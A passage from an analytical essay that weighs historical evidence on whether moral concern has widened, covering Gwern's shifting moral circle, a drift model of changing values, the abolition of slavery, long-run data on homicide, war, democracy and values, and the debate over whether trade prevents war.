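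Sacred animals have lost their protection too. Gwern wonders whether snakes are better off as ordinary animals in an expanded circle than they were as sacred ones, and what would happen to India's cows if Indians gave up Hinduism. Medieval courts even acquitted rats and insects, though they could also convict them.

Families used to make offerings to their ancestors, while many people today can't name their great-grandparents. People dug up Egyptian mummies by the thousand and burned them as fuel or ground them into paint. Gwern writes that there has "never been a worse time to be dead". The living also feel less bound by what the dead wanted. When William of Wykeham founded New College, Oxford, in 1379, he provided for ten chaplains, three clerks and sixteen choristers, mainly to pray for his soul. Gwern quotes Richard Dawkins, a fellow of the college, who reports that it now offers two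 prayers a year.

Moral concern for infants and fetuses has risen and fallen. Early Roman law required fathers to kill badly deformed newborns. The empire later banned infanticide, but the Christian writer Tertullian complained that people ignored the ban. Christians condemned infanticide early on, but their opposition to abortion hardened more gradually. Many countries now allow abortion. Gwern points out that if a fetus is a person, the millions of abortions each year would cancel out centuries of moral progress. The use of torture by courts has also risen and fallen, in northern Europe and in China. Gwern doubts that American prisons, which keep at least 50,000 men in solitary confinement, are much of an improvement on flogging.

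Gwern ends by asking whether we should speak of a shifting circle instead of an expanding one. The obvious objection is that nobody wrongs Pan by ignoring him, because Pan doesn't exist. Gwern replies that believers in progress can always count any growth of the circle as progress and dismiss any shrinkage by saying there was never anything there to exclude. That is a fair warning, but it doesn't show that gods have interests. The dead are a better example, since everyone agrees that William of Wykeham existed and knows what he wanted, but people stopped thinking that his wishes mattered very much.

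Of the beings on Gwern's list, the dead are also closest to the position humans might be in if AI surpassed them. They produced their successors and can no longer help or harm them. One important difference is that living humans could still suffer. But Petersen hoped that a machine would adopt its makers' purposes, and the fellows of New College largely abandoned their founder's.

### Changes of belief and circumstance

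Some apparent progress may not involve any change in values. Gwern quotes C. S. Lewis, who argued that people stopped executing witches because they stopped believing in them. Lewis said that if we thought some of our neighbors were using magical powers from the devil to kill people, we would want to execute them too.

This argument also undermines part of Gwern's case, because if giving up belief in witches isn't moral progress, then giving up belief in gods isn't moral decline.

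In other cases, people behave better because they are safer. The United States hasn't executed anyone for treason in decades, although many Americans have spied for foreign governments. During the Revolutionary War, Benedict Arnold could have handed the British a fort that controlled the way into New York. Gwern doubts that a modern traitor could do comparable damage, except perhaps with nuclear secrets, and the United States did execute Julius and Ethel Rosenberg for nuclear espionage.

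People can also behave better because they have less to gain from behaving badly. In Scott Alexander's dialogue *Contra Huemer On Morals* (Slate Star Codex, 2015), a character says that rich people rarely shoplift because they have no need to. The character adds that the line between American states that defended slavery and those that condemned it roughly matched the line between places that could and couldn't grow cotton, and expects everyone to start respecting animals as soon as someone invents a good substitute for meat.

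A woman who isn't burned as a witch is better off, whatever the reason. But if people treated others better because they were safer or less tempted, we can learn little from their record about how a powerful agent would behave when it could gain a lot by mistreating someone.

### Three biases

Survivorship bias, histories written by the winners, and the habit of judging the past by present values can each make history look more like progress than it was.

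Survivorship bias hides exterminated peoples, including those in Darwin's forecast, because they leave few advocates. It can also make the distant past look worse than it was. Cofnas (2019), in *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, argues that hunter-gatherers overthrew their dominant males a couple of hundred thousand years ago and then lived as rough equals, at least among adult men. Farming brought hierarchy back, and warlike farming societies exterminated or absorbed the foragers they met. If so, written history begins with the societies that won, and part of the later trend towards equality is a return to how foragers had lived. But the foragers were often violent towards outsiders, so such a return doesn't explain why concern for strangers would grow.

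Winner's history depends on who writes the record and sets the standard, and it can occur even if the losers survive. Lecky, who gave Singer the image of the expanding circle, also ranked England's crusade against slavery among the "three or four perfectly virtuous pages" in the history of nations (Wyman-McCarthy, 2023, *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*). Britain was then powerful enough to help make opposition to slavery a test of a civilized country. Historians among colonized peoples might have chosen a different test. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown told the 80,000 Hours podcast that Western Europeans went on to use their record of abolition as an excuse for colonizing other peoples.

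Butterfield objected to judging the past by present values. Doing so would be a problem even if every people had survived and written its own history. A simple model shows how large the effect could be.

### How aimless change can look like progress

Suppose that every moral question has two possible answers, and that in each century a society switches its answer to any given question with probability p, for no good reason. Let A(t) be the chance that people t centuries ago gave the same answer as people today. For an answer to match ours one century further back, either it matched at t and didn't switch in between, or it differed at t and did switch. So

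A(t + 1) = (1 − p)A(t) + p(1 − A(t)).

Since people today agree with themselves, A(0) is 1, and the solution is

A(t) = (1 + (1 − 2p)^t)/2.

Suppose a society's answer to each yes-or-no moral question has a 10% chance of flipping every century. On average, people ten centuries ago would have agreed with us on about 55% of questions, barely more than chance. Agreement rises to 66% five centuries ago, 82% two centuries ago and 90% one century ago. Anyone who treats today's answers as correct will see a thousand years of steady improvement, even though the answers changed at random.

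The improvement even seems to speed up. Agreement rises by about 11 points between ten and five centuries ago, and by 10 points in the last century alone. People in every century would see the same curve leading up to themselves, including people five centuries ago, who would disagree with us on about a third of the questions.

The model supports McCluskey's warning that growing agreement with present values is poor evidence of moral progress, though it doesn't show that morality drifts at random.

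### Evidence that could rule out drift

One reply is to use measures that don't depend on present values. People with very different moralities could agree on how many murders a city had or how many of its inhabitants were slaves, and scholars have compiled long-run figures of this kind. But someone still has to decide what to count, and William of Wykeham might have chosen prayers for the dead, which would show a collapse.

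Another reply is that some reformers saw the changes coming. Benjamin Lay, an eighteenth-century Quaker who had witnessed slavery in Barbados, spent years trying to turn other Quakers against it, and most people mocked him. In the model, someone who picks a question at random and predicts that the answer will be different in a century has a 10% chance of being right. The chance of getting three such predictions right by guessing is one in a thousand.

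But if a thousand reformers each make three predictions, about one should get all three right by luck, and people will remember that one and forget the others. The philosopher William MacAskill, for example, keeps a picture of Lay on his desk, according to Wyman-McCarthy. Reformers also help bring about the changes they predict, so their success may show that they were persuasive rather than that history was already moving in that direction. A full list of forecasts, written down in advance and all scored later, would be more convincing evidence.

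Gwern finds it odd that anyone could predict moral progress. If people know which of their views they will later reject, why don't they reject them now? Thomas Jefferson's example suggests an answer, since he saw that slavery would end but kept owning slaves. Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, says that many people in the eighteenth century already thought slavery was wrong but did nothing about it. When people fail to act on their beliefs, an observer may be able to guess how their behavior will change if acting becomes easier.

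### Many societies moving the same way

The philosopher Michael Huemer's *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016) gives the most ambitious argument against drift. He lists nine matters on which attitudes have become more liberal: war, murder, slavery, democracy, women's suffrage, racial segregation, torture, execution and colonization. He uses "liberal" to mean treating people as moral equals, respecting their dignity and opposing needless violence. He says the changes were not a random walk because they fit a single coherent outlook, have gone in the same direction for centuries and affected nearly every society. He concludes that people are slowly discovering objective moral truths.

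In his account, this happens in small steps. In any period, a few people are slightly less biased than their neighbors. John Locke argued for tolerating other religions but would not extend that tolerance to atheists. Once society had accepted the tolerance Locke did argue for, later reformers could go further.

Under the drift model, the odds are about 1,400 to one against people ten centuries ago disagreeing with us on all nine of Huemer's matters. But the calculation assumes that Huemer chose the nine without knowing how they had turned out. He says it is difficult to think of any issue on which attitudes have moved the other way, yet Gwern lists several, including the standing of ancestors. A defender of Huemer could answer that the standing of ancestors has nothing to do with liberal values. That may be so, but the trend is then narrower than a general widening of moral concern.

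The changes also helped cause one another. Brown told 80,000 Hours that the movement for women's rights came directly out of the campaign against slavery, so Huemer's nine changes amount to fewer than nine independent pieces of evidence.

The same problem affects his claim about many societies. Alexander's dialogue points out that important men now wear neckties in France, Russia, China and Nigeria, but nobody takes this as evidence that neckties are objectively correct. India has a two-chamber parliament partly because Britain has one and once ruled India. The dialogue adds that an observer in 1750, after three centuries of European expansion, could have concluded that history tends towards colonialism.

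There is strong evidence that the abolition of slavery spread from one country to others. Brown says that no country abolished slavery independently of Britain's example or force, and that Portugal, France and the Netherlands gave up their slave trades under British pressure. The first claim seems slightly too strong, because enslaved people in Haiti began to overthrow slavery there in 1791, before Britain had abolished even the trade. But Brown's evidence still greatly weakens the claim that countries reached abolition independently. Huemer gives abolition dates for 49 countries. If each had decided independently by tossing a coin, the chance that all 49 would choose abolition would be about one in 560 trillion, but if one had tossed a coin and the other 48 had copied it, the chance would be one in two.

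Huemer can reply that science spreads by imitation too. Astronomers in Japan and Egypt didn't each work out the age of the Earth independently, but their agreement is still some evidence because scientists anywhere can check the measurements. The nearest equivalent for morality may be whether people keep a norm after the power that imposed it declines. Slavery has stayed illegal everywhere since Britain lost its empire, although it continues in secret, so abolition seems to have depended on more than British force.

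Cofnas explains why separate societies would move in the same direction without appealing to moral truth or imitation. Most people in any society dislike being bullied by their rulers, and they push back when they can. And as life becomes less violent, people become more sensitive to the violence that remains. This also explains why women and colonized peoples did so much to free themselves. Like other accounts based on power, it applies less to beings that can't push back.

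In *Testing Moral Progress*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson argues that a steady trend in moral views is evidence against learning. If you are 30% sure that slavery is wrong and expect to be 90% sure next year, you should be 90% sure now. A rational learner's opinions should therefore change unpredictably as new evidence arrives. Hanson thinks the trend fits better with growing wealth, because richer nations tend to share certain values and nations move towards those values as they get richer.

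Hanson's point about learning applies to ideal reasoners, and Huemer never claims that societies resemble them. If people's beliefs can differ only slightly from their neighbors', a society could approach the truth in small, predictable steps. Hanson's point about wealth is harder to answer, but Brown rejects wealth as an explanation for abolition because the richest nations of eighteenth-century Europe were deeply committed to slavery.

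### Whether abolition had to happen

Brown thinks abolition was far from inevitable. Slaveholding was normal for most of recorded history, and when British activists founded a society against the slave trade in 1787, the trade was near its height. Most historians no longer accept the simplest economic explanation, that abolition merely ended a trade that was already failing.

In Brown's account, the American Revolution led to the British campaign against slavery. Slavery had benefited nearly everyone with power in the British Empire, so they had little reason to discuss it. When the colonies and Britain fell out, each side blamed the other for slavery. After the war, opposing it became a way for British people to show that they and their country were virtuous. Quakers could also use the cause to strengthen their group identity, and evangelicals to make piety fashionable. Parliament abolished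 the slave trade in 1807 and passed an act to abolish slavery itself in 1833.

Brown thinks the movement was unlikely to start, but that once it existed, some kind of legislation against slavery or the slave trade became far more likely. MacAskill draws on Brown's work in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) and agrees that abolition was not inevitable. Wyman-McCarthy notes that Brown stresses the unusual moment, while MacAskill stresses the choices activists made in it.

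MacAskill's method may exaggerate the role of chance. In a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, he says he focuses on the parts of the story that seem surprising or hard to explain. That leaves out most of the resistance by enslaved people, which would probably have happened however history went. But enslaved people had resisted for thousands of years without ending slavery as an institution, so their resistance alone can't explain why it ended when it did.

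If history could be restarted a hundred times from the year 1700, Huemer should expect slavery to end in nearly all of the reruns, though at different dates and through the efforts of different people. He should expect much the same for women's rights and the abolition of torture. Brown should expect many reruns in which no antislavery movement starts in the 1780s and slavery remains legal well into the twentieth century. MacAskill should expect different outcomes even among the reruns that include an American Revolution, depending on what a few activists did. If morality merely drifts, some reruns should end with people who approve of slavery more than their ancestors did and regard this as progress. Nobody can run this test, and Brown says there is no way to know how events would have turned out.

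The disagreement also depends on the length of time considered. If a lasting movement against slavery had a 10% chance of starting in any century, the chance of one starting within three centuries would be 27%, but within thirty centuries it would be 96%. So abolition could have been a lucky accident in 1787 and still have been very likely eventually. But about thirty centuries of recorded slaveholding passed before 1787 without such a movement, and at that rate the chance of this happening was only 4%. Either the chance per century was much lower than 10%, or something about the eighteenth century raised it.

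Whatever widened moral concern, it can't have been more trade alone. Brown describes the Atlantic slave trade as a partnership between the rich and powerful of two continents, who conspired to exploit people too weak or poor to stop them. European and African merchants cooperated across an ocean, often for generations, and the people they bought and sold gained nothing from that cooperation.

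## What long-run records of violence, rights and values show

Counts of killings, slaves or voters avoid some of the problems of judging the past by present values, but they may be reliable for only a century or two and may measure something other than moral concern. A few huge events can also determine whether they seem to rise or fall.

### Homicide

The psychologist Steven Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) is the best-known attempt to show with numbers that violence has declined. In *Frequently Asked Questions about The Better Angels of Our Nature*, Pinker counts war, genocide and deliberate famines as violence, as well as murder, assault and rape.

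Pinker's strongest evidence is on homicide. English court and county records suggest that 14th-century Oxford had about 110 homicides a year per 100,000 people, while mid-20th-century London had fewer than one, according to Scientific American's *The Decline of Violence*. The criminologist Manuel Eisner searched for similar records across Europe and found that the rate fell from about 100 to less than one, as Pinker recounts in Reason's *The Slow Death of Violence*.

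Chance can't explain a fall this large in the homicide rate, because most killings have one victim and are largely unrelated, so no single event can move the rate very far. Modern surgeons save some victims who would once have died, but this could hardly account for a hundredfold difference. The record's main limit is that it mostly covers Europe.

It is less clear whether the fall in homicide reflects greater moral concern. People may kill less often because they fear the police, even if they care no more about their neighbors. Most killers also live near their victims, so homicide rates are weak evidence of how people treat outsiders.

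### The size of wars

War is much harder to judge. Pinker estimates that war killed about 500 people per 100,000 each year in societies without a state, far more than in modern countries. But GiveWell (2015), a charity evaluator, calculated that the two World Wars and the regimes of Stalin and Mao alone killed about 50 people per 100,000 per year, averaged over the whole 20th century, which was enough to cancel out Europe's earlier fall in homicide.

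Some critics object to using death rates at all. If a band of 100 people loses two men in a raid, its death rate is 2,000 per 100,000, and a country of 100 million would have to lose two million people to match it. According to the Scientific American article *Steven Pinker*, the researchers Dean Falk and Charles Hildebolt took population size into account and found that groups without a state were, on average, no more or less violent than organized societies. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), the computer scientist Aaron Clauset adds that dividing war deaths by world population amounts to assuming that a war in Yemen would get deadlier if Canada's population doubled. Rates are still a good guide to how much danger an ordinary person was in, but a worse guide to whether societies have become less willing to fight.

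The biggest difficulty is that a few wars account for most of the deaths. Clauset finds that the sizes of wars between states follow a power law above about 7,000 battle deaths. The chance that such a war kills at least x people is proportional to x^(−0.53), so wars ten times as deadly are only about 3.4 times as rare. Of 100 wars with at least 10,000 battle deaths, about 30 should have at least 100,000, nine at least a million, and two or three at least ten million. Those two or three would probably kill more people than all the rest combined. Many decades can easily pass without a war that large, and the death toll will then look low even if the danger hasn't changed.

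Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, collected 565 conflicts since AD 1 that each killed more than 3,000 people. Conflicts that killed at least five million came 93 years apart on average. If such conflicts occur at random at that rate, the chance of going sixty years without one is e^(−60/93), or about 52%. Cirillo and Taleb found no trend in the number of large conflicts since 1500. They excluded earlier centuries from this test because too many conflicts are missing from the record.

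People have mistaken a lull in war for a lasting decline before. Cirillo (2020), in *Forecasting*, quotes the historian Henry Thomas Buckle, who wrote in 1858, while the Taiping rebellion was devastating China, that the steady decline of war "must be evident, even to the most hasty reader of European history". Estimates of the rebellion's death toll run from about 10 million to 70 million, according to Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*. Yet Correlates of War, the dataset scholars of war use most, lists only about 111,000 deaths, partly because it counts only battle deaths and has no figure for the rebellion's early phase.

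### Whether the peace since 1945 was luck

Clauset tested whether the postwar peace could be due to chance, using the 95 wars between states that Correlates of War lists from 1823 to 2003. He called a war large if it caused at least 26,625 battle deaths, which put it in the top quarter. Nineteen large wars began in the 117 years up to 1939, and only five in the next 64. Clauset then created artificial histories by keeping the date of every war and drawing its size at random from the real sizes. About 62% of these histories contained a period at least as long and as peaceful as 1940 to 2003. If large wars continued at their postwar rate, it would take about another hundred years to rule out chance by the usual statistical standard.

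With so few large wars, the test could easily miss a halving of the risk, so its result doesn't show that nothing changed. Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that the rate of large wars stayed constant and that it dropped in 1940. The best-fitting drop, from one large war every 6.2 years to one every 12.8 years, makes the actual counts about 3.3 times as likely as a constant rate does. After seeing the record, this person should be at most 77% confident that the rate dropped, and less confident if they chose 1940 only after looking at the data.

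The political scientist Bear Braumoeller looked for a decline in war in several ways in *Only the Dead* (2019). He found no long-term decline in any of them, although states started fewer conflicts after the Cold War, according to the Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019). If there are 50 wars in the next century, he estimates about a 13% chance that at least one will kill more than 1% of the world's population in battle, which works out to about 0.3% per war. Braumoeller also thinks that international orders, such as the Western one since 1945, keep the peace among their members but make war with rival orders more likely. If so, wider cooperation inside a bloc could make the world more dangerous for everyone outside it.

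Fagan and colleagues' findings are more favorable to Pinker. They looked for dates when the pattern of battle deaths changed, using a method that doesn't require choosing the dates in advance. They found likely changes around 1910 and 1950, on either side of the World Wars, and others around the 1830s and 1994. But this may mean only that the years from 1910 to 1950 were exceptionally violent and that violence then returned to normal levels.

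In 2020 the political scientist Dan Reiter pointed out in *Only the Dead and the Future of War* that there had been no war between states since 2003, except arguably the fighting between Russia and Ukraine. The world hadn't gone that long without one since before Napoleon, and Reiter suggested that the peace Pinker described might only have been delayed. Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine less than two years later.

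The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (*UCDP*, 2026) counted 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most since its records began in 1946. Eight of them were between states, also a record and up from two in 2023. Organized violence killed about 244,600 people in 2025, including at least 94,700 in the war between Russia and Ukraine. The total is about 3 per 100,000 people, still far below GiveWell's figure of 50 for the worst atrocities of the 20th century. A few years of high or low violence are also weak evidence of a trend.

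### Slavery and forced labor

The trend in slavery law is clear, and its dates are well documented. Much of the world allowed slavery in 1800, and no country's law recognizes it today.

People's actual behavior is harder to measure. The International Labour Organization and its partners estimated that about 50 million people were living in modern slavery in 2021, including about 28 million in forced labor and 22 million in forced marriages (UN News, *50 million people in modern slavery*, 2022). Both numbers had risen over the previous five years.

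The share of people in slavery has probably fallen a lot since the nineteenth century, but nobody has a consistent series that shows how much. The modern estimate uses a much wider definition than older counts. The American census of 1860 counted only people whom others legally owned, and found nearly 4 million, about one in eight of the country's inhabitants. The modern estimate covers about one in 160 people worldwide, and it includes anyone forced to marry. By that definition, the total for 1800 would have to include many wives, and probably most of Russia's serfs. The recent rise is based on only two estimates, for 2016 and 2021.

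### Votes that count for less

The right to vote has spread almost as widely as the ban on slavery. In 1893 New Zealand became the first self-governing country to let women vote in national elections. Today nearly every country that holds elections lets women and men vote on equal terms, though a vote gives people much less power where the government can't lose.

The V-Dem Institute in Sweden tries to measure how democratic countries are. It relies on ratings by more than 4,200 scholars and other experts, and its data go back to 1789. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 36 democracies fifty years ago, a peak of 95 in 2016, and 87 at the end of 2025, when there were 92 autocracies. Some countries are so close to the line that the true number of democracies at the end of 2025 could be from 74 to 95.

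The share of people living in democracies fell from 50% in 2005 to 26% in 2025. Another 46% live in what Nord and colleagues call electoral autocracies, which hold elections but fall short of democratic standards. Most people living under autocracy can therefore still vote, so a measure of the legal right to vote alone would miss most of this decline.

The size of the decline in democracy depends on whether one averages over countries or people. The average country's score is about the same as in 1995, 10% below its peak. Weighted by population, the average is back to its 1978 level, 30% below its peak. Large countries account for the difference. The number of people with democratic rights fell from 3.9 billion in 2016 to 2.2 billion in 2025, according to Our World in Data, and 1.4 billion of those who lost them live in India.

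The average over people better describes how humanity is doing. But the average over countries is probably better for testing what causes democracy to spread, because India's decline is a single political event, even though it affects 1.4 billion people. By either measure, the world is more democratic than it was in the early 1970s but less democratic than it was fifteen years ago.

The recent decline also goes beyond elections. Huemer listed torture among the matters on which attitudes had become more liberal, but Nord and colleagues find that torture became substantially worse in 33 countries between 2015 and 2025. Freedom of expression deteriorated in 44 countries and improved in only eleven over the same period, whereas in the 1990s it improved in 52 and deteriorated in five.

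### National values moving apart

The World Values Survey has asked people around the world about their values since 1981. By 2022, about 406,000 people had taken part in the 76 countries it surveyed more than once. Forty questions about values appeared in all seven rounds, and the countries' average answers moved further apart on 27 of them.

Countries diverged most on questions about tolerance and obedience. The spread between countries, measured by the standard deviation of their averages, rose by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 61% on euthanasia, and 42% on whether children should learn obedience. Between each country's first and latest surveys, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan.

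Across all forty questions, however, the change was small. The typical country's distance from the world median grew by about 0.003 per round on a scale from 0 to 1, or roughly 0.02 from the first round to the seventh. On the questions with the largest changes, most of the divergence came in the first five rounds.

Countries' values can also grow further apart while changing in the same direction. Between 2000 and 2020, average income per person rose from about $25,000 to $50,000 in both Canada and Hong Kong. On a scale where 1 means that homosexuality is always justifiable, Canada's average score rose from 0.49 to 0.74 and Hong Kong's from 0.29 to 0.44. Both became more tolerant, but the gap between them grew by half.

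If countries all go through the same change but some start earlier, their values will diverge at first and converge later. Suppose every country eventually moves from 0.2 to 0.8 on some question, but half start forty years before the rest. The gap between the two groups could grow from zero to 0.6 and then close. Anyone who looked only at the first forty years would wrongly conclude that the countries were moving apart for good. Different starting times might explain why Hong Kong and Canada diverged, but not why Australia and Pakistan did, because those two moved in opposite directions on obedience.

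The survey is evidence against the view that wealth and global contact will bring all societies to the same values fairly soon. Rich Western countries moved furthest from the rest of the world, while average views on the questions that divided countries most stayed about the same in Asia and Africa. After adjusting for wealth and a few other differences, countries that were more open to the world were no closer to the global median than others. Countries also became more like their neighbors, as the link between geographic closeness and similar values roughly doubled in strength, from 0.16 in the first round to 0.35 in the seventh. If human societies keep different values as they become richer and more capable, greater capability alone probably doesn't lead to a single set of values.

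But the survey doesn't settle whether the moral circle has grown, because the questions whose answers changed most are about personal freedom. Someone can come to believe that a neighbor's divorce is justifiable without giving more weight to the interests of foreigners.

### Animals on farms

The law now protects farmed animals more than it used to. Britain passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822. The United States has required humane slaughter for cattle and pigs since 1958, though the government doesn't apply that law to chickens. The European Union banned the barest cages for laying hens in 2012.

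Over much the same period, people began to raise and kill far more animals. They slaughtered roughly 7 billion chickens in 1961, when the United Nations' figures begin, and now slaughter more than 70 billion a year. The human population grew much more slowly, so the number killed per person rose from about two a year to about nine. The figures rely on government reports and leave out fish, which people kill in even larger numbers.

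Better laws can easily fail to make up for this growth. If reforms had halved the suffering of each chicken while the number of chickens rose tenfold, total suffering would still have risen fivefold. Most people who buy more chicken do so because they are richer and chicken has become cheaper, not because they want to be cruel. But if their concern for chickens had grown as much as the laws suggest, it should have had more effect on what they buy.

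### Which records support the trend

The fall in European homicide and the legal abolition of slavery are the clearest long-run trends. Democracy has spread over the past half-century, but much of that gain has disappeared since the early 2000s. The record of wars doesn't yet show whether the world has become safer or has just been lucky. Values have diverged slightly between countries, and the number of farmed animals has grown much faster than the human population.

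More data could settle some of these questions. If Pakistan and similar countries become more tolerant over the next few rounds of the World Values Survey, the divergence will look like a delay. A few more forced labor estimates using the same definitions would show whether the recent rise is real. War is the hardest case because Clauset's test requires another century of data. Researchers can instead study what makes particular pairs of countries fight, including whether trade makes war between them less likely.

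Even complete versions of these records would only partly test the directional argument, because none of them directly measures whether people care about outsiders for their own sake. A better measure would be how much people give up for those who can't repay them, such as refugees or the poor in distant countries with no strategic value. Finding out what causes such concern would also require data from periods when trade, education and safety moved in different directions, because if all three rise together, the record fits explanations based on any of them.

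## Whether trade between states prevents war

The theory of the commercial peace holds that trade between states makes war between them less likely. It is one part of the directional argument, and researchers have tested it unusually thoroughly, on thousands of pairs of countries. Kant's "spirit of commerce" is one version of the theory, but Montesquieu published the idea almost fifty years earlier. In Book Twenty of *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), he wrote that two nations that trade come to depend on each other, since one has an interest in buying and the other in selling, and that commerce therefore inclines them to peace. Neither nation has to care about the other for trade to have this effect. Even if the theory is true, it mainly supports the claim that powerful parties will cooperate, not the claim that they will include the weak.

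### What Angell argued

In *The Great Illusion* (1910), the British writer Norman Angell argued that war was irrational and that governments fought because they held naive beliefs about what they could gain. He wrote that his thesis was "not that war is impossible, but that it is futile", even for the winner. People often remember him as claiming, four years before the First World War, that trade had made war impossible, but the World Peace Foundation's *The Great Illusion 114 Years On* points out that this is a misreading.

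Angell's reason was that much of a modern country's wealth consists of credit and contracts, which an invader can't carry home. An army that looted the Bank of England would start a panic that ruined banks and merchants in its own country. In the trade-or-seize comparison, this makes V, the value of what the attacker can take, small and c, the cost of taking it, large.

Most of the countries that won the war of 1914 came out of it poorer, which is consistent with Angell's argument that war had stopped being profitable. But the war gives reason to doubt that leaders will notice when this is so. The argument is also weaker for assets such as oil fields and farmland, which an invader can use without the owners' cooperation.

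### How trade might keep the peace

Good Authority's *What World War I can tell us about international commerce and war* sorts theories of how trade might prevent war by whether economic ties deter states, inform them or transform them. The simplest theory is deterrence. War interrupts trade, so a state with more trade to lose has more reason to avoid fighting.

In *Investing in the Peace* (2001), Gartzke, Li and Boehmer doubt that the cost of losing trade is enough to prevent war. They imagine two states disputing $100. Fighting would cost each state $20, and each has an even chance of winning the whole sum, so war is worth $30 to each on average. Both would do better with any split that gives each more than $30. The states will fight only if they fail to agree on such a split. Gartzke and colleagues think this happens mostly because neither state knows how much the other is willing to suffer,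 and a state that badly wants to avoid war has reason to hide it.

Suppose that state A makes one final offer, knowing only that a war would cost B anything from $0 to $40, with every amount equally likely. A does best by offering $40 and keeping $60. B will refuse if war would cost it less than $10, so the chance of war is 25%. Now suppose war would also cost B $10 of trade with A. B would always accept $40, but A knows that B has more to lose, so A's best offer drops to $35 and the chance of war is 12.5%. Trade makes war less likely here, but A's tougher bargaining cancels half of the benefit. If A would lose $10 of trade too, its best offer rises to $40 and there is no war.

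Gartzke and colleagues conclude that the cost of lost trade may occasionally deter minor contests but generally won't prevent disputes. That seems too pessimistic when both sides depend on the trade, though it is a fair warning when only one does.

One account of how economic ties prevent war emphasizes the information they provide about a government's resolve. Anyone can claim to be determined, but a government that lets its own economy suffer over a dispute is probably serious. Investors tend to move their money out of a country when war looks likely, so a leader who keeps up a threat despite these losses gives the other side reason to believe it. The other side can then improve its offer before anyone fights. On this account, economic ties help prevent war because governments can show resolve by damaging them, and states with close ties might have more disputes but fight less often.

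Finally, trade can change who has influence within a country. Gartzke and colleagues cite Etel Solingen's argument that groups favoring open economies can form coalitions across borders, and that the governments they support come to want peace. They also cite Paul Papayoanou's point that trade can make aggression easier. If one country is content with its borders and its trading partner isn't, businesses in the contented country may oppose confronting a country they sell to.

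### The statistical dispute

The strongest evidence for the theory comes from John Oneal and Bruce Russett, who studied nearly 10,000 pairs of states between 1885 and 1992. They measured militarized disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. Most such disputes never become wars. *Causes of Peace* (Oneal and Russett 2001) reports that the yearly chance of a dispute was 43% lower than a typical pair's for pairs in which both states depended economically on their trade. It was 33% lower for pairs with higher levels of democracy, 24% lower for pairs that shared membership of many international organizations, and 71% lower for pairs with all three characteristics.

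Katherine Barbieri's 1996 article, *Economic Interdependence*, covers 270 disputes and 14 wars from 1870 to 1938. She found that closer trade ties went with more conflict in that period. In her later book, *The Liberal Illusion*, she warned policymakers against relying on trade to bring peace.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as dependence. Barbieri measured trade with one partner as a share of a country's total trade, while Oneal and Russett measured it as a share of the whole economy, which is the better guide to what a war would cost. Suppose one country's foreign trade equals 4% of its income, and half of that trade is with a neighbor. Another country's foreign trade equals 80% of its income, and 5% of that trade is with a neighbor. By Barbieri's measure, the first country is ten times as dependent on its neighbor as the second. By Oneal and Russett's, it is half as dependent,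 because trade with the neighbor equals 2% of the first country's income and 4% of the second's.

Russett and Oneal (1999), in *Assessing the Liberal Peace with Alternative Specifications*, answered Barbieri and other critics with data for 1950 to 1992 and found that trade still reduced conflict. According to Gartzke and colleagues, Russett and Oneal also found that trade was associated with more conflict only among pairs of states that analysts usually consider irrelevant because they have little opportunity to fight.

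Gartzke and colleagues then repeated Oneal and Russett's analysis and added measures of financial and monetary ties. These ties usually had a clear association with peace, while the effect of trade became marginal or disappeared. That fits their theory of signals, since investors react to the risk of war faster than importers do. In 2007, Gartzke argued that open financial markets explain the peace among democracies, but Han objects in *The capitalist peace revisited* that missing data and flaws in the model weaken that argument.

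### Peace as a cause of trade

All these studies face the problem that states trade less with likely enemies. Suppose trade has no effect on war. There are 100 friendly pairs of states, each with a 1% chance of a dispute each year, and 100 hostile pairs, each with a 9% chance. Merchants prefer safe routes, so 80 of the friendly pairs trade heavily but only 20 of the hostile ones do. The average yearly chance of a dispute is then 2.6% for pairs that trade heavily and 7.4% for the rest. A researcher who didn't account for which pairs were already hostile would conclude that trade cuts the risk by 65%.

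Oneal and Russett tried to address this problem by testing whether past trade between two states helped predict disputes after accounting for the pair's past disputes, and found that it did. They also cite their earlier finding that a dispute reduced trade by only about 8%, which suggested that most of the influence ran from trade to peace. But merchants can anticipate a dispute, and if they stop trading before it starts, the fall in trade will predict the dispute without having caused it.

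Omar Keshk, Rafael Reuveny and Brian Pollins estimated the effect of trade on conflict and the effect of conflict on trade at the same time. *For better trade, give peace a chance* (2010) summarizes their finding that conflict strongly and consistently reduces trade, while any sign that trade brings peace is "weak and inconsistent". Their results varied with their assumptions and supported several rival theories.

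In *Trade Does Promote Peace*, Hegre, Oneal and Russett (2010) blame the way such studies handle size and distance. Neighbors trade more than distant countries do, but they also fight more, because they have borders to fight over. A study that ignores distance will therefore make trade look more dangerous than it is. When they accounted for both size and distance, they again found that trade promotes peace. They add that leaders would be irrational to ignore a cost they can foresee. That is a good reason to expect some effect, but the cost of lost trade could still be small compared with what the leaders are fighting over.

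A better approach is to find something that changes trade without directly changing the chance of war. *The "Peace Dividend" of International Trade*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, uses the improvement of air transport relative to shipping. Cheaper air freight increases trade between two countries more if ships between them have to sail around a continent. Using data from 1962 to 2014, the paper finds that trade significantly reduced both the chance and the intensity of conflict. Better aircraft also carry soldiers, tourists and diplomats, who could affect conflict in ways unrelated to trade. Still, the result makes it harder to believe that the association between trade and peace comes entirely from peaceful countries choosing to trade.

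### One partner or many

Even if trade with a country discourages war with that country, trade with everyone else may not. Martin, Mayer and Thoenig (2008), in *Make Trade Not War?*, built a model in which two states have a dispute and bargain over it, each with private knowledge of how well it would do in a war. In simplified notation, the chance that the dispute turns into a war is

P = 1 − (L/V)², where L = k + τb − am.

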